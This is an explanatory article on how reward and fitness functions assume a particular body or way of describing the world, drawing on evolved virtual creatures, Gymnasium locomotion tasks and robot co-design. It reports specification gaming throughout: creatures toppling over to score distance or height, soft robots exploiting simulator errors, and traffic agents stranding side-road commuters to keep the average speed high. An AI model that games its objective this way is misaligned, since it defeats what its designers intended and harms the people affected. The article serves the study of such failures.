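# Objectives that assume an agent's body or its way of describing the world

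## What an objective takes for granted

In artificial intelligence, an objective is any rule that scores what an agent does or brings about. The rule may refer to metres travelled, the height of a torso, a foot on the floor or a state of the world. It can work well until the agent gets a different body or starts describing the same situation in different categories, and then fail badly even though the rule itself hasn't changed. No single field studies these failures. They occur in simulated evolution, robotics, vehicle regulation and the theory of rational agents, and people in each use their own terms for them.

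de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, so a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent. An agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, for instance "when the bumper touches something, back up and turn".

An objective turns a situation into a number, and different fields have different names for it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function gives the score the agent is trained to accumulate, such as a point for each gram of dust it collects. An evolutionary algorithm uses a fitness function to select which individuals reproduce, such as the distance a simulated animal covers in ten seconds. A utility function assigns numbers to states of the world, such as 1 if a parcel is at the right door and 0 if it is anywhere else.

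An agent's body plan, or morphology, consists of its parts, their sizes and how they join. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work that optimises bodies and controllers together, also includes the material and the placement of sensors and motors. By this broader definition, two otherwise identical robot dogs have different body plans if their cameras are in different places. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, categories and states in which its model describes the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) The ontology of a chess program contains pieces, squares and whose turn it is to move, but no objects outside the game, such as chairs.

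### Where the assumptions sit

It helps to split an objective in two:

score = r(f(x))

Here x is the full situation, meaning the agent's body, its surroundings and what is happening. The feature map f extracts from x the few variables that the objective uses, and the scoring rule r turns those variables into a number. For the vacuum cleaner, f returns the weight of the dust bag and r gives one point per gram.

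This form is common. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the reward a weighted sum of features, so r is just a list of weights. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) writes the reward as g(f, θ), where f is the features of a state, θ is a set of adjustable parameters, and g may be a neural network. Much of the effort in such work goes into getting r right, but the assumptions about bodies and categories are mostly in f, and usually nobody has written them down.

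One example comes from Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks on which researchers test learning algorithms. In the task documented on the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, a two-legged figure has to move forward as fast as it can without falling over. At each time step it receives 5 points if it is "healthy", plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared joint torques, minus a small penalty for hard contacts. The figure is "healthy" if the height of its torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres, and the run ends if the torso leaves that range. A figure moving at two metres per second therefore earns 7.5 points a step before penalties, two thirds of them for keeping its torso within that range.

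The simulator tracks torso height as a state variable. The definition of "healthy" does not mention legs, balance or falling, and it does not need to for the original figure. Its torso starts at about 1.4 metres, so if the torso sinks below one metre, the figure has most likely fallen.

The same objective can give wrong results when the robot changes. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement explains how to load other robots into the same tasks, including the OP3, a small humanoid. It gives the OP3 a healthy range of 0.275 to 0.5 metres, which does not overlap the original range. With the default setting, an OP3 standing upright would count as fallen and its run would end at once. "Healthy" still means the same thing and is still worth five points, but the default range is the wrong test of it for the OP3.

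The Foundation's tutorial *Load custom quadruped robot environments* points out that the check uses absolute height, so anyone whose scene has ground at different levels should set the limits to infinity. Finite limits therefore depend on a level floor as well as a body of a certain size.

The split between f and r is a convention, and the height limits could be counted as r because they are thresholds in a scoring rule. It is more useful, though, to put into f everything needed to get from the situation to what the designer cared about, such as whether the figure is up and how hard it is straining, and to leave to r only what each of these is worth. One awkward case shows why. When the tutorial loads a four-legged robot called the Go1 into a task designed for a simpler four-legged figure, it cuts the weight on effort from 0.5 to 0.05, because the Go1 has stronger motors. The weight looks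 like pure r, but it has to change because f reports effort in raw motor commands, and a given command means something different in another machine. If f had reported effort as a share of what the motors could deliver, the weight might not have needed to change.

A reward could also skip f and score the robot's observations directly. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that this loses nothing relevant in principle, provided the observations hold enough information, but that learning a reward that holds up across so large an input space takes a massive amount of varied data. Such a reward would also depend more heavily on the body than a reward on torso height does, because the humanoid's raw observation is by default a list of 348 numbers that follows its joints and limbs one by one.

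Wang and colleagues observe that in most work on robots, people design the body by hand, treat it as a fixed part of the environment and optimise only the controller. A designer who works with only one body has no reason to say which of its features the objective relies on, so the assumptions go unstated. Designers who expect many bodies avoid many of these assumptions, but not all. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train a single policy on 50 legged robots (15 four-legged, 31 two-legged and 4 six-legged) with one reward function. They scale terms to each robot's size, mass or number of joints, and they average over joints and feet so that a robot with more of them does not face larger penalties. Their reward carries over from a dog to a crab, but it would not carry over to a snake, because four of its 23 terms are about feet and another penalises departures from a nominal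 height of the base.

### Three ways for the reading to fail

When the body or the description changes, f can go wrong in three ways:

1. The named thing no longer exists. *Example: "keep both feet down", for a snake-like robot.*
2. The name now picks out something else. *Example: "count the steps of the front feet", for a robot that has reared up and uses its front feet as hands.*
3. The named thing remains but no longer goes with what was wanted. *Example: torso height as a sign of standing, once bodies can be tall.*

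Philosophers of language have long debated a problem similar to the snake's missing feet. A phrase such as "the King of France" presupposes that there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recounts that Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false if France has no king, while P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a sentence can lack a truth value. Programmers choose between these views without noticing. Code that looks up a foot, finds none and stops with an error treats "both feet are on the floor" as neither true nor false, as Strawson would, while code that returns zero treats it as false, as Russell would.

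A slight rewording of the reward gives a worse result than either. "No foot is off the floor" is always true of a snake, so a snake would receive the full reward whatever it did. The averaging that Bohlinger and Peters use also fails for a snake, because an average over no feet is zero divided by zero. Similar problems can arise without a change of body. If an agent replaces a classical model of physics with a quantum one, the new model may not contain the atoms that its goal referred to.

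The same literature offers a way to find such assumptions, because a presupposition typically survives negation. "The knave stole the tarts" and "the knave did not steal the tarts" both presuppose that there is a knave. Likewise, a reward for keeping both feet down and a penalty for keeping both feet down both require an agent with two feet. One can therefore find what an objective assumes about a body by reversing its sign and checking what must still be true for the score to make sense.

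Whether a name can come to refer to a different part depends largely on how it refers. A fixed reference, such as "the block that was lowest at the start", keeps referring to the same part whatever happens to that part. A role description, such as "whichever part is lowest at this moment", refers to a part by what it does now, so it can move from one part to another.

The four-legged task in the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page rewards forward movement according to the displacement of one "main body". The user identifies this part by name or number, and the default is number 1, the torso. The default works for the Go1 because its number 1 is the trunk. In a model where number 1 is a different part, the reward would track that part by default, and no error message would appear. The two-legged task avoids this risk by measuring the displacement of the centre of mass, which every model has.

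The third failure is the hardest to notice, because everything the objective mentions still exists and keeps its meaning. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* task begins with the figure on the ground, and the main reward at each step is proportional to the absolute height of its torso, not the height gained since the last step. For a body of fixed size, torso height is a sensible sign of standing up. But a large enough figure lying flat on its back has a higher torso than the original figure does when standing, so it collects more reward for lying still than the original does for standing up. Evolved creatures have exploited a similar flaw by growing tall and falling over to score distance.

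### Telling this apart from ordinary misspecification

Objectives fail for many reasons unrelated to a change of body. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a reward as misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective, the one the developers had in mind. The OP3's torso height fits that definition. Because almost everything else that can go wrong with a reward fits it too, the definition is little help in deciding what to repair.

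A narrower test is whether the objective worked for the original body and description but failed when only those changed. The OP3 example easily meets this test because the task and code stayed the same while the robot changed.

A case from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, does not. They trained simulated cars to keep traffic moving where a side road joins a highway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge with little disturbance. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the side road and never merge, which kept the more numerous highway cars fast and left the passengers on the side road stuck. The body and the categories were the same throughout, so the flaw had been in the objective from the beginning, and a more capable agent found it. (Pan and colleagues call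 this sort of error "ontological", by which they mean that the reward and the true aim use different measures for one concept. That is not the same thing as an agent changing its ontology.)

The lava example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues comes closer. An engineer builds a robot to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass, and trains a perception system to recognise the kinds of ground she expects. When the robot encounters lava, the perception system produces a meaningless classification, the reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. The fault lies in f, because the engineer would have penalised lava if any feature had represented it. But the robot's body and categories are unchanged and only the ground is new, so strictly the case fails the test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, to be interpreted in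 light of the setting she designed it for. If the body was a fixed part of that setting, their diagnosis also applies when the body changes.

Many real cases mix the two problems. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the block over instead. Nobody had altered the arm or the block, so this is ordinary misspecification. But the reward also relied on the name "bottom face", and that face's role changed when the flip put it on top.

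Besides enlarging the networks, Pan and colleagues varied how finely the agent could control acceleration. With finer control, the measured reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Finer control makes the agent more capable, but it also changes the agent's body, on any definition of the body that includes motors. This is therefore another experiment that mixes a change in capability with a change of body, perhaps unintentionally.

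Cases like that expose a weakness in the test's use of "worked". An objective may seem to have worked for the original body only because no agent had searched hard enough for the flaw, and a new body may just make the flaw easier to reach. The obvious control is to train an agent in the old body for longer, or with a larger network, and see whether the same failure appears. If it does, the new body was not the cause. Otherwise, the new body is more likely to be the cause, though an even more capable agent might still find the flaw while using the old body.

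## Fitness measures in evolved virtual creatures

Simulated evolution is a good place to look for failures of this kind because each generation brings new bodies while the objective stays the same. Karl Sims, then at the computer company Thinking Machines, bred animals made of blocks in a simulated physical world. He tested several hundred creatures at a task, let the most successful reproduce with random changes to their genes, and repeated the process with the offspring (Sims 1994, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*).

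A typical population had 300 creatures, and each test lasted about ten simulated seconds. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with the fittest parents producing the most. Runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, so about 24,000 new creatures were tested in a 100-generation run, all with the same fitness function.

### Bodies grown from graphs

A creature's genes were a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node gave the dimensions of a rigid block, the type of joint attaching it to the previous block, and how many times the block could repeat. Each arrow gave the position, angle and scale of the next block, and whether to mirror it. To grow a body, the program started at one node and followed the arrows, adding a block at each node it reached. A node with an arrow back to itself produced a chain of blocks, like a tail. Two arrows to the same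 node, one of them mirrored, produced a pair of matching limbs, so a single mutation could lengthen both.

The nodes also contained pieces of the creature's "brain", so a copied limb came with its own copy of the circuit that moved it. Sensors measured joint angles, contact with surfaces and the direction of a light. Simple processing units added or compared these signals, or generated rhythms, and their outputs drove the joints. The maximum force at a joint depended on the cross-section of the blocks it connected, while weight depended on their volume, so larger creatures were weaker relative to their weight, as larger animals are.

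Sims labeled parts such as legs and heads in his diagrams to help readers, but nothing in the genetic graph marked a block as either. His fitness functions therefore could not reward a creature for lifting its feet, for example. Each one had to measure something that any body made of blocks has.

### Four measures and their assumptions

For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, added the drag of water and scored the speed of the creature's centre of mass. He used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough. The measure works as well for an eel as for a box with paddles. It assumes that a creature's centre of mass moves only when the creature travels, which is less safe for bodies that can unfold.

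Sims used "walking" to mean any movement over land. He restored gravity, added a floor with friction and again scored speed, ignoring vertical movement. This measure assumes that the body is low enough to gain little speed by falling over.

The fitness measure for jumping was the greatest height above the ground reached by the creature's lowest part. An alternative was the average height of the lowest part over the whole test, which favours repeated hopping over a single leap. Both measures can be applied to any body, because every body has a lowest part.

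The fourth task was following a light. Sims put the light in a different place in each of several trials and averaged the creature's speed toward it. With only one trial, a creature that always went left would have scored well if the light happened to be on the left. The score did not use the light sensors' readings, so it would have worked unchanged for a creature that found the light in some other way.

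### Falling over as a way of travelling

The walking measure did not produce walking at first. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of stories from researchers who study evolution in computers, Sims's creatures evolved to be tall and rigid instead of developing limbs. They moved by falling over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

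A tall creature could score well on average speed by falling over. Take an evenly built pole of height H metres that topples without sliding. Its centre of mass starts above its foot and ends H/2 to one side, so over ten seconds the pole averages H/20 metres per second. If it has enough momentum to somersault over its top end and land flat again, its centre of mass moves three times as far horizontally. A ten-metre pole would average 0.5 metres per second with a plain fall and 1.5 with the somersault. Both speeds grow in proportion to height, so selecting for speed also selected for height. Growing taller was also easy because it needed only a change to a block's dimensions, whereas walking needed limbs and a circuit that moved them in a useful order.

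For tall bodies, speed no longer indicated walking, because a creature could also gain speed by falling. The experiment had no original body to use as a control, but a height limit would serve much the same purpose. A 20 cm creature gains only 10 cm from a fall, or 30 cm with a somersault, however long evolution runs. The fitness measure had the same flaw for short bodies, but they gained little by exploiting it.

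Sims changed the starting state instead of the score. Before each test, he ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle force until the height of the centre of mass reached a stable minimum, so that a creature that was going to collapse did so before scoring began. This is neater than a height limit because it doesn't rule out tall walkers. In principle, though, a tower on a broad enough base could remain standing until the test began and then tip itself over.

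He added another safeguard in a second set of experiments, in which two creatures had eight seconds to gain control of a cube lying between them. Each creature started behind an imaginary plane that sloped up and away from the cube, positioned so that it touched both the plane and the floor. Taller creatures therefore had to start further back. If the plane rose at 45 degrees, for example, a creature would start one metre further back for each extra metre of height, and falling over could gain it no more than that extra metre.

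The score in this contest depended on the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on the creature's surface. If the two final distances were d₁ and d₂, the first creature scored

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second scored 2 − f₁. A creature that finished one metre from the cube while its opponent was three metres away got 1.5, and the opponent got 0.5. Touching the cube on its far side brought extra credit, as a rough measure of surrounding it.

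Any point on a creature's surface counted, so the measure did not favour hands over other parts. Some creatures crawled to the cube like inchworms and others walked. The overall winner knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. A few still reached it by falling forward and landing on top. Whether that was cheating is debatable, because a creature lying on the cube does control it. Falling is a poor substitute for walking mainly because the creature can't keep doing it.

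### How much the stories prove

The accounts in the collection are first-hand. Its authors include Sims and the researchers behind the jumping creatures and soft robots described below. But Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Stories selected for being surprising can show that these failures occur, but not how often. Nobody counted the experiments in which an obvious measure worked the first time. Lehman and colleagues argue that the number and variety of their examples suggest that such surprises are common. That may well be right, but this sample can't establish it, and they suggest surveying researchers to find out.

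Taylor and Massey, who rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000, provide some independent support. In their technical account, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they found the fitness function "surprisingly difficult to get right" even when they wanted only forward movement. They do not give failure rates either.

### The jumper and the pole

In work published in 2008, Peter Krčah used a different simulator to evolve creatures that could jump. His first fitness measure was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. Lehman and colleagues report that this usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

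If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it starts at 7.5 cm and reaches about 14.5 cm at the top of the jump, so more than half of the score comes from standing still. A tower built as a uniform pole also has its centre of gravity at half its height, so it outscores the jumper without moving if it is taller than about 29 cm.

Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. Motionless towers no longer scored well, because their bottom block never leaves the floor. The new experiments produced some extremely tall creatures whose measured jumps were nearly ten times better. When Krčah watched them, he found that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung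 up into the air.

When a 70 cm pole flips upside down, its foot ends up about 70 cm high, ten times as high as a real 7 cm jump would raise it. A heavy head helps because it releases energy as it falls, which can swing the light foot upwards.

The table compares a creature that actually jumps with a uniform 70 cm pole that either stands still or topples until it is upside down. It also includes the jumping measure that Sims used in 1994. All scores are approximate and in centimetres.

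| Measure | 15 cm jumper | Pole standing still | Pole toppling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity (Krčah's first) | 14.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Block lowest at the start (Krčah's second) | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Whichever part is lowest at each moment (Sims's) | 7 | 0 | close to 0 |

Sims's measure gives the toppling pole a score near zero because it uses the height of the body's lowest part, and one end of the pole is nearly always on or near the ground. When the foot goes up, the head becomes the lowest part.

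Krčah's second measure used a fixed reference, while Sims's used a role description. "The block that was lowest at the start" reliably picks out a creature's underside only while the creature stays the right way up, and bodies that didn't could evolve.

Describing a body part by its role does not always give a better measure, though. "Whichever part is highest" is also a role description, and it would reward tall bodies. Sims's measure works because it uses the lowest part. If that part is 7 cm up, every part is at least 7 cm up, which is very nearly what it means to have jumped. Krčah's measure gave information about only one block. Some objectives also need a fixed reference. In Sims's contest, the cube had to remain the same cube wherever the creatures pushed it, while any part of the body could reach it.

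Even the lowest-part measure could fail for some bodies. A tall creature with light legs might fold them up faster than its trunk falls. A freely falling body drops only about 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a creature that pulled its legs up by 50 cm in that time would have its lowest part about 45 cm off the ground without having jumped. Sims reported no such creatures, only a number of simple jumpers. His limit on muscle strength may have helped, since thin legs were also weak.

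### Creatures that unfold, and a head used as a foot

A similar idea helps when fitness is based on distance travelled. In some of Taylor and Massey's runs, creatures started in a compact, folded position, then opened out in one direction. This shifted their centre of mass and raised their fitness, although they hadn't travelled in any useful sense. As an alternative, Taylor and Massey tried scoring the distance moved by the body part that moved least. A high score then requires every part to move, so a creature that unfolds while leaving one end in place scores zero.

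Some swimmers also gave one push and then drifted to a halt. Giving more weight to speed late in the test, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, but populations still often got stuck with one-push swimmers. These swimmers were better than most of the random creatures in the first generations, so they took over, and small mutations seldom turned one push into repeated strokes.

Taylor and Massey thought that a sufficiently careful specification could presumably rule out each unwanted behaviour, but that this defeated one of their purposes, which was to state a goal in general terms and let evolution work out the details. They still got plenty of good swimmers, many of them snake-like, and even straightforward measures sometimes produced what they wanted.

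In *Emergent Morphology*, Jeffrey Ventrella named one part of his simulated animals, the "head," which was the point where the first body segment began. It had no eyes or brain and did not have to be at the front or the top. Besides rewarding locomotion, Ventrella experimented with rewarding the animals for holding the head high and penalizing them for moving it or hitting it on the ground.

*Emergent Morphology* reports that without these extra terms in the fitness measure, one population used the head as a third foot. A reward for head height produced more upright bodies, some of which looked vaguely human except for a large, kangaroo-like tail that propped them up. When the penalty for head movement was too large, the population stopped moving, because travelling also moves the head. Another population travelled in the opposite direction to the one the head pointed in.

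The name "head" always referred to the same point, but it did not make that point act like a head. Real animals usually hold their heads up, fairly steady and out of the way of their feet. Ventrella had to specify these properties separately and adjust their weights by trial and error.

### Soft robots and the length of a time step

An objective can also depend on the body without its wording showing it. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels. Some cubes swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. The basic fitness measure was the distance between the robot's centre of mass at the start and after ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 1,000 generations.

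A simulator advances time in small steps, and shorter steps are more accurate but take longer to compute. To save computing time, this simulator estimated how short the steps needed to be from the number of cells in the robot, using shorter steps for robots with more cells. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, so they were simulated with long steps.

Long time steps let the bottom cells sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out with an upward force. This added energy that had no physical source, and the robots used it to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team increased the damping at contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the program calculated the time step.

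In the formula score = r(f(x)), the error was in x, the simulated situation, which became physically impossible for bodies with few cells. The feature map f correctly read the position of the centre of mass, and r correctly rewarded greater distance. A designer could not have found the problem by reading the fitness function, because the assumption about body size was in a different part of the program, which was meant to save time.

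Sims also had trouble with his simulator, whose first method for calculating motion built up errors when parts moved fast. Some swimmers gained speed by rapidly twitching small body parts. The finished system estimated the error in each step and adjusted the step's length accordingly. This bases accuracy on how the creature moves, which is safer than guessing from how many parts it has.

Researchers still use simple measures of distance for evolved bodies. The robots in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) consist of voxels on a two-dimensional grid, and their fitness depends on progress in one horizontal direction. A robot that does not move gets −5, and one that reaches the target at the last possible moment gets about +1. The score does not refer to any body part, but a separate rule admits only robots with at least three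 active voxels. Sims also used such rules, giving zero fitness to creatures with too many blocks or with blocks that stayed stuck inside one another. These rules make at least some of the assumptions about bodies explicit, so later designers can find them.

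## Rewards when the body is optimised too

Sims let one evolutionary process change bodies and brains together. Engineers now more often search for a robot's body with one method and train its controller with another, usually reinforcement learning. The combined task is co-design, which Wang and colleagues define as a pair of nested problems. If B is a body, π a controller and F the fitness function, then

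π*(B) = the π that maximises F(π, B)

B* = the B that maximises F(π*(B), B)

The inner problem is to find the best controller for each body, and the outer problem is to find the body that performs best with its best controller. If a long-legged robot can reach eight metres after training and a short-legged one can reach six, the outer search selects the long-legged robot, even if it kept falling over early in training.

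The outer search makes a flawed objective more dangerous because it tries thousands of bodies and keeps the highest scorers. If F overrates very tall bodies, the search is likely to select them, whereas a designer with one body may never notice the flaw.

In principle, the reward can depend on the robot's design. Luck, Ben Amor and Calandra (2019), in *Data-efficient Co-Adaptation of Morphology and Behaviour with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as r(s, a, ξ), where s is the state, a the action and ξ the design, but shorten it to r(s) to keep the formulas readable. The short form is closer to common practice, which uses the same reward function for every body. The design still affects the score through s. Luck and colleagues point out that a robot that starts in a standing position starts higher if its legs are longer. A reward for torso height would therefore favour the longer-legged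 robot before either robot moved.

Recent methods mostly keep the shared reward and improve the search. In *Bridging Body and Brain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one network edits the body and another controls it, and both learn from the same task reward. The method also gives a one-off bonus at the end of the design stage if the body resembles one of a small set of reference designs, which it moves towards better bodies during training. This bonus depends on the design, but it is meant to organise the search and doesn't measure whether the task reward suits the body.

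### Limits on leg size

*Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018) used a learning algorithm to set the leg dimensions of standard simulated walkers along with the weights of their controllers. The four-legged Ant had 36 adjustable numbers, three for each of its twelve leg parts. Each could change by up to 75% of its original value in either direction. The motors stayed the same.

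Over ten runs, the Ant averaged 3,139 points with its original body and 5,267 with a learned one. Even the worst run with a learned body (4,427) beat the best with the original (3,447). In the run that Ha describes in detail, nearly all the leg parts became longer and all became thinner. A two-legged walker improved much less on easy ground, from 345 to 354 points, but on a course with pits and obstacles the adjustable body cut the time to solve the task from 40 hours to 12.

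Ha also tried putting the body into the reward explicitly. To encourage small legs, he multiplied the two-legged walker's reward by

1 + log(original leg area / new leg area)

On easy ground, this produced legs with 8% of the original area. With natural logarithms, the multiplier for such legs is about 3.5, so the walker's raw score of 323 counted as about 1,140. A walker trained without the bonus had a higher raw score, 359, and 33% of the original leg area. The bonus would have raised its score to only about 760.

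This formula sets no minimum leg size. The multiplier rises by about 0.69 every time the leg area halves, and on easy ground most of the leg dimensions shrank almost to the lower limit. On the obstacle course, the legs shrank only to 27% of their original area because the walker needed longer legs to get past the obstacles. The formula also fails for large legs. Legs 75% longer and 75% wider than the originals have about three times the area, which makes the multiplier slightly negative, so losing points would raise the walker's final score. Ha reports no such case, presumably because the bonus pushed the search toward smaller legs.

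Ha set the 75% limits to preserve the design's intended structure and to avoid the unrealistic bodies that the method can otherwise produce. When he removed them, the algorithm usually grew longer rear legs early in training, so that the walker could tumble further along the course. He also tried a logarithmic scale for leg size, which makes extreme sizes easier to reach. The result was an extremely tall walker that "solved" the task by falling over and landing at the exit, much as Sims's creatures had done.

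So the reward for progress worked only for bodies fairly close to the original. The limits kept bodies within that range, and anyone who reused the reward without them would have lost that protection. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use the two-legged walker as their worked example of co-design and keep the limits. They also warn that many co-design methods still search with few constraints, which can lead to trivial solutions that transfer poorly to other tasks.

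### Staying "healthy"

Many standard locomotion tasks, like the Humanoid task, have a "healthy" condition on torso height. The one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker must also keep their torsos upright, within a range of angles.

A height condition assumes that a low torso means a fall, so a crab-like robot that walks well with its belly near the ground would fail it. An angle condition assumes that the body has a right way up, so a robot that travels by rolling would violate it on every turn. With a fixed body, these assumptions do little harm and speed up learning, because the controller spends less time flailing on the floor. In co-design, they also rule out whole families of bodies, so a search that returns only tall, upright robots doesn't show that such robots are best.

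Some co-design benchmarks have removed the bonus for staying alive. *BodyGen* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no such bonus in any of its ten environments. The reward at each step is the distance moved divided by the time taken. In the Crawler environment, a small penalty for effort, averaged over the limbs, is subtracted from this reward.

Two of the environments keep a height limit. A run ends if the "root limb", the limb from which the program starts building the body, drops below 0.7 in Cheetah or 1.0 in TerrainCrosser, where the ground has gaps. The root limb could end up as a hip, a head or a foot, since the program is free to add limbs around it. A two-metre-tall robot standing with its root limb at ankle height would count as having fallen.

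The distance formula, as Lu and colleagues print it, uses the absolute value of the movement in each step, so a body can travel in either direction and does not need a front. But a body that rocked one metre forward and one metre back would earn as much as one that travelled two metres. They report an average improvement of 60% over the strongest earlier method, but they measured it with the training reward, so the score alone would not reveal a body that earned its reward by rocking.

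### A different reward for each body

Designers can limit size and posture to keep bodies close to those the reward suits, or they can change the reward to suit the body. Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboMoRe* that a single fixed reward confines robots to a narrow range of movements, even though a long-legged robot might do best by jumping and a squat one by rolling.

Their method separates the training reward R, from which the controller learns, from the fitness F, which measures how well the trained robot does. It searches for the best pair:

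B*, R* = the B and R that maximise F(π(B, R))

Here π(B, R) is the controller that results from training body B with reward R. The reward can now include anything that helps a particular body learn, because it no longer determines which body is selected.

To test the idea, they built one simulated ant with short legs and another with long legs. They trained each with two rewards, one with an added term for spinning and the other with one for bouncing. The short-legged ant covered about 109 units of distance by rolling and 37 by jumping. The long-legged ant covered 60 by jumping and only 5 by rolling, because it kept overturning.

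The short-legged ant wins easily when both ants are trained with the rolling reward, and the long-legged ant does when both are trained with the jumping reward, so the choice of training reward can change the ranking of bodies. If each ant gets the reward that suits it, the short-legged ant wins on distance. But the long-legged ant is much slimmer, and it wins on distance per unit of volume by 1,458 to 289. So even when R is separate from F, whoever chooses F still has to decide what counts as a better body.

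The full system uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write the rewards and the body dimensions. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the simulator code without its reward function, and the robot's file with the dimensions blanked out. The model proposes 25 bodies and five rewards, and is instructed to make each new one quite different from those before it. After training all 125 combinations, the system alternately revises the body and the reward in the best 5%, keeping a change only if the fitness measure improves.

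Fang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows the results for five of their eight tasks, measured as fitness divided by the robot's volume.

| Task | Neither optimised | Reward only | Body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22 | 98 | 6,190 | 10,464 |
| Ant, jumping | 6.1 | 279 | 6.3 | 396 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,985 | 7,946 | 67,992 | 129,441 |
| Swimmer | 6.8 | 15.6 | 22,010 | 21,931 |
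| Walker | 15 | 22 | 1,401 | 1,483 |

In most tasks the body made far more difference than the reward. Once the body was free to change, a new reward nearly doubled the result for the Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running figure, but added only 6% for the Walker and nothing for the Swimmer. The exception is jumping, where a new reward brought a large gain. If the fixed reward for that task was the Ant's usual one, which rewards running forward, the gain shows only that a reward for running is a poor way to teach jumping.

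There is also evidence that the same reward can produce different ways of moving. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) describes a method that sorted 500,000 random bodies into 40 groups of similar shape and trained one controller for each group. Bodies competed only within their group. Although all of them had the same task of moving across flat ground, the results included four-legged and two-legged runners, crabs, spinners and rollers. Earlier methods, in which all bodies competed with each other, often produced only cheetah-like runners.

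The sameness that worries Fang and colleagues may therefore come partly from the competition. Spinning takes longer to learn than running, so spinners are eliminated early if they compete with runners from the start. Separate competitions wouldn't fix a reward that scores some bodies wrongly, such as one with a strict height condition, but they seem worth trying before writing a separate reward for every body.

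Rewards written for a particular robot can also contain mistaken assumptions about its body. The best reward for the Half-Cheetah includes a bonus for symmetry between "left" and "right" actions, with alternate motors assigned to each side. The Half-Cheetah has no left or right side, only one front leg and one back leg. The mistake probably had little effect, because another term in the same reward is the exponential of speed divided by effort. At a speed of 1 and an effort cost of 0.1, that term is worth about 22,000 points, while the symmetry term changes the score by at most one point.

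The best reward for the Walker adds up the sines of its joint angles, with the comment "Assuming indices 2-6 are joint angles", but that range covers only five numbers and the Walker has six joints. The best rewards for the Ant, the Hopper and the Walker also keep the standard "healthy" bonus, although it was written for very different bodies.

### A cheetah 77 times smaller

The main results of *RoboMoRe* use a measure called efficiency, which is fitness divided by the robot's volume. For the Half-Cheetah, efficiency rose from 11,975 with the standard body and reward to 495,374 with the optimised ones, about 41 times higher. Its fitness, the distance it covered, fell from 253.69 to 135.71. Dividing fitness by efficiency gives the volume of each body:

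standard body: 253.69 / 11,975 = 0.0212

new body: 135.71 / 495,374 = 0.000274

The new body has about 1/77 of the original's volume. If it had shrunk evenly in every direction, each length would be about 23% of the original. The new body travels a little over half as far as the original did.

Fang and colleagues intended to reward savings in material. Their prompt defines fitness as walking distance divided by material cost, a measure they chose to discourage the language model from simply making robots bigger. The small cheetah is therefore a good solution to the problem they set. In six of the eight tasks, the new robot used less material and also beat the standard one on distance or height. Only the Half-Cheetah and the Walker did worse.

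Still, the measure strongly favours smaller robots. Halving every length of a robot cuts its volume to an eighth, so the smaller robot has the higher efficiency as long as it covers more than an eighth of the distance. Something other than the measure therefore has to limit how small the robot gets.

In Sims's simulation, a creature that shrank also grew weaker. In *RoboMoRe*, the language model can set 24 dimensions of the Half-Cheetah but not its motor strength, so the small robot keeps the motor settings of the large one. The volume in the formula includes limbs but no motors or batteries. A real robot of that size would need smaller motors and might not go half as far. Ha's walkers also kept their original motors, but they had to carry a head of constant size, so at least part of the load did not shrink with the legs.

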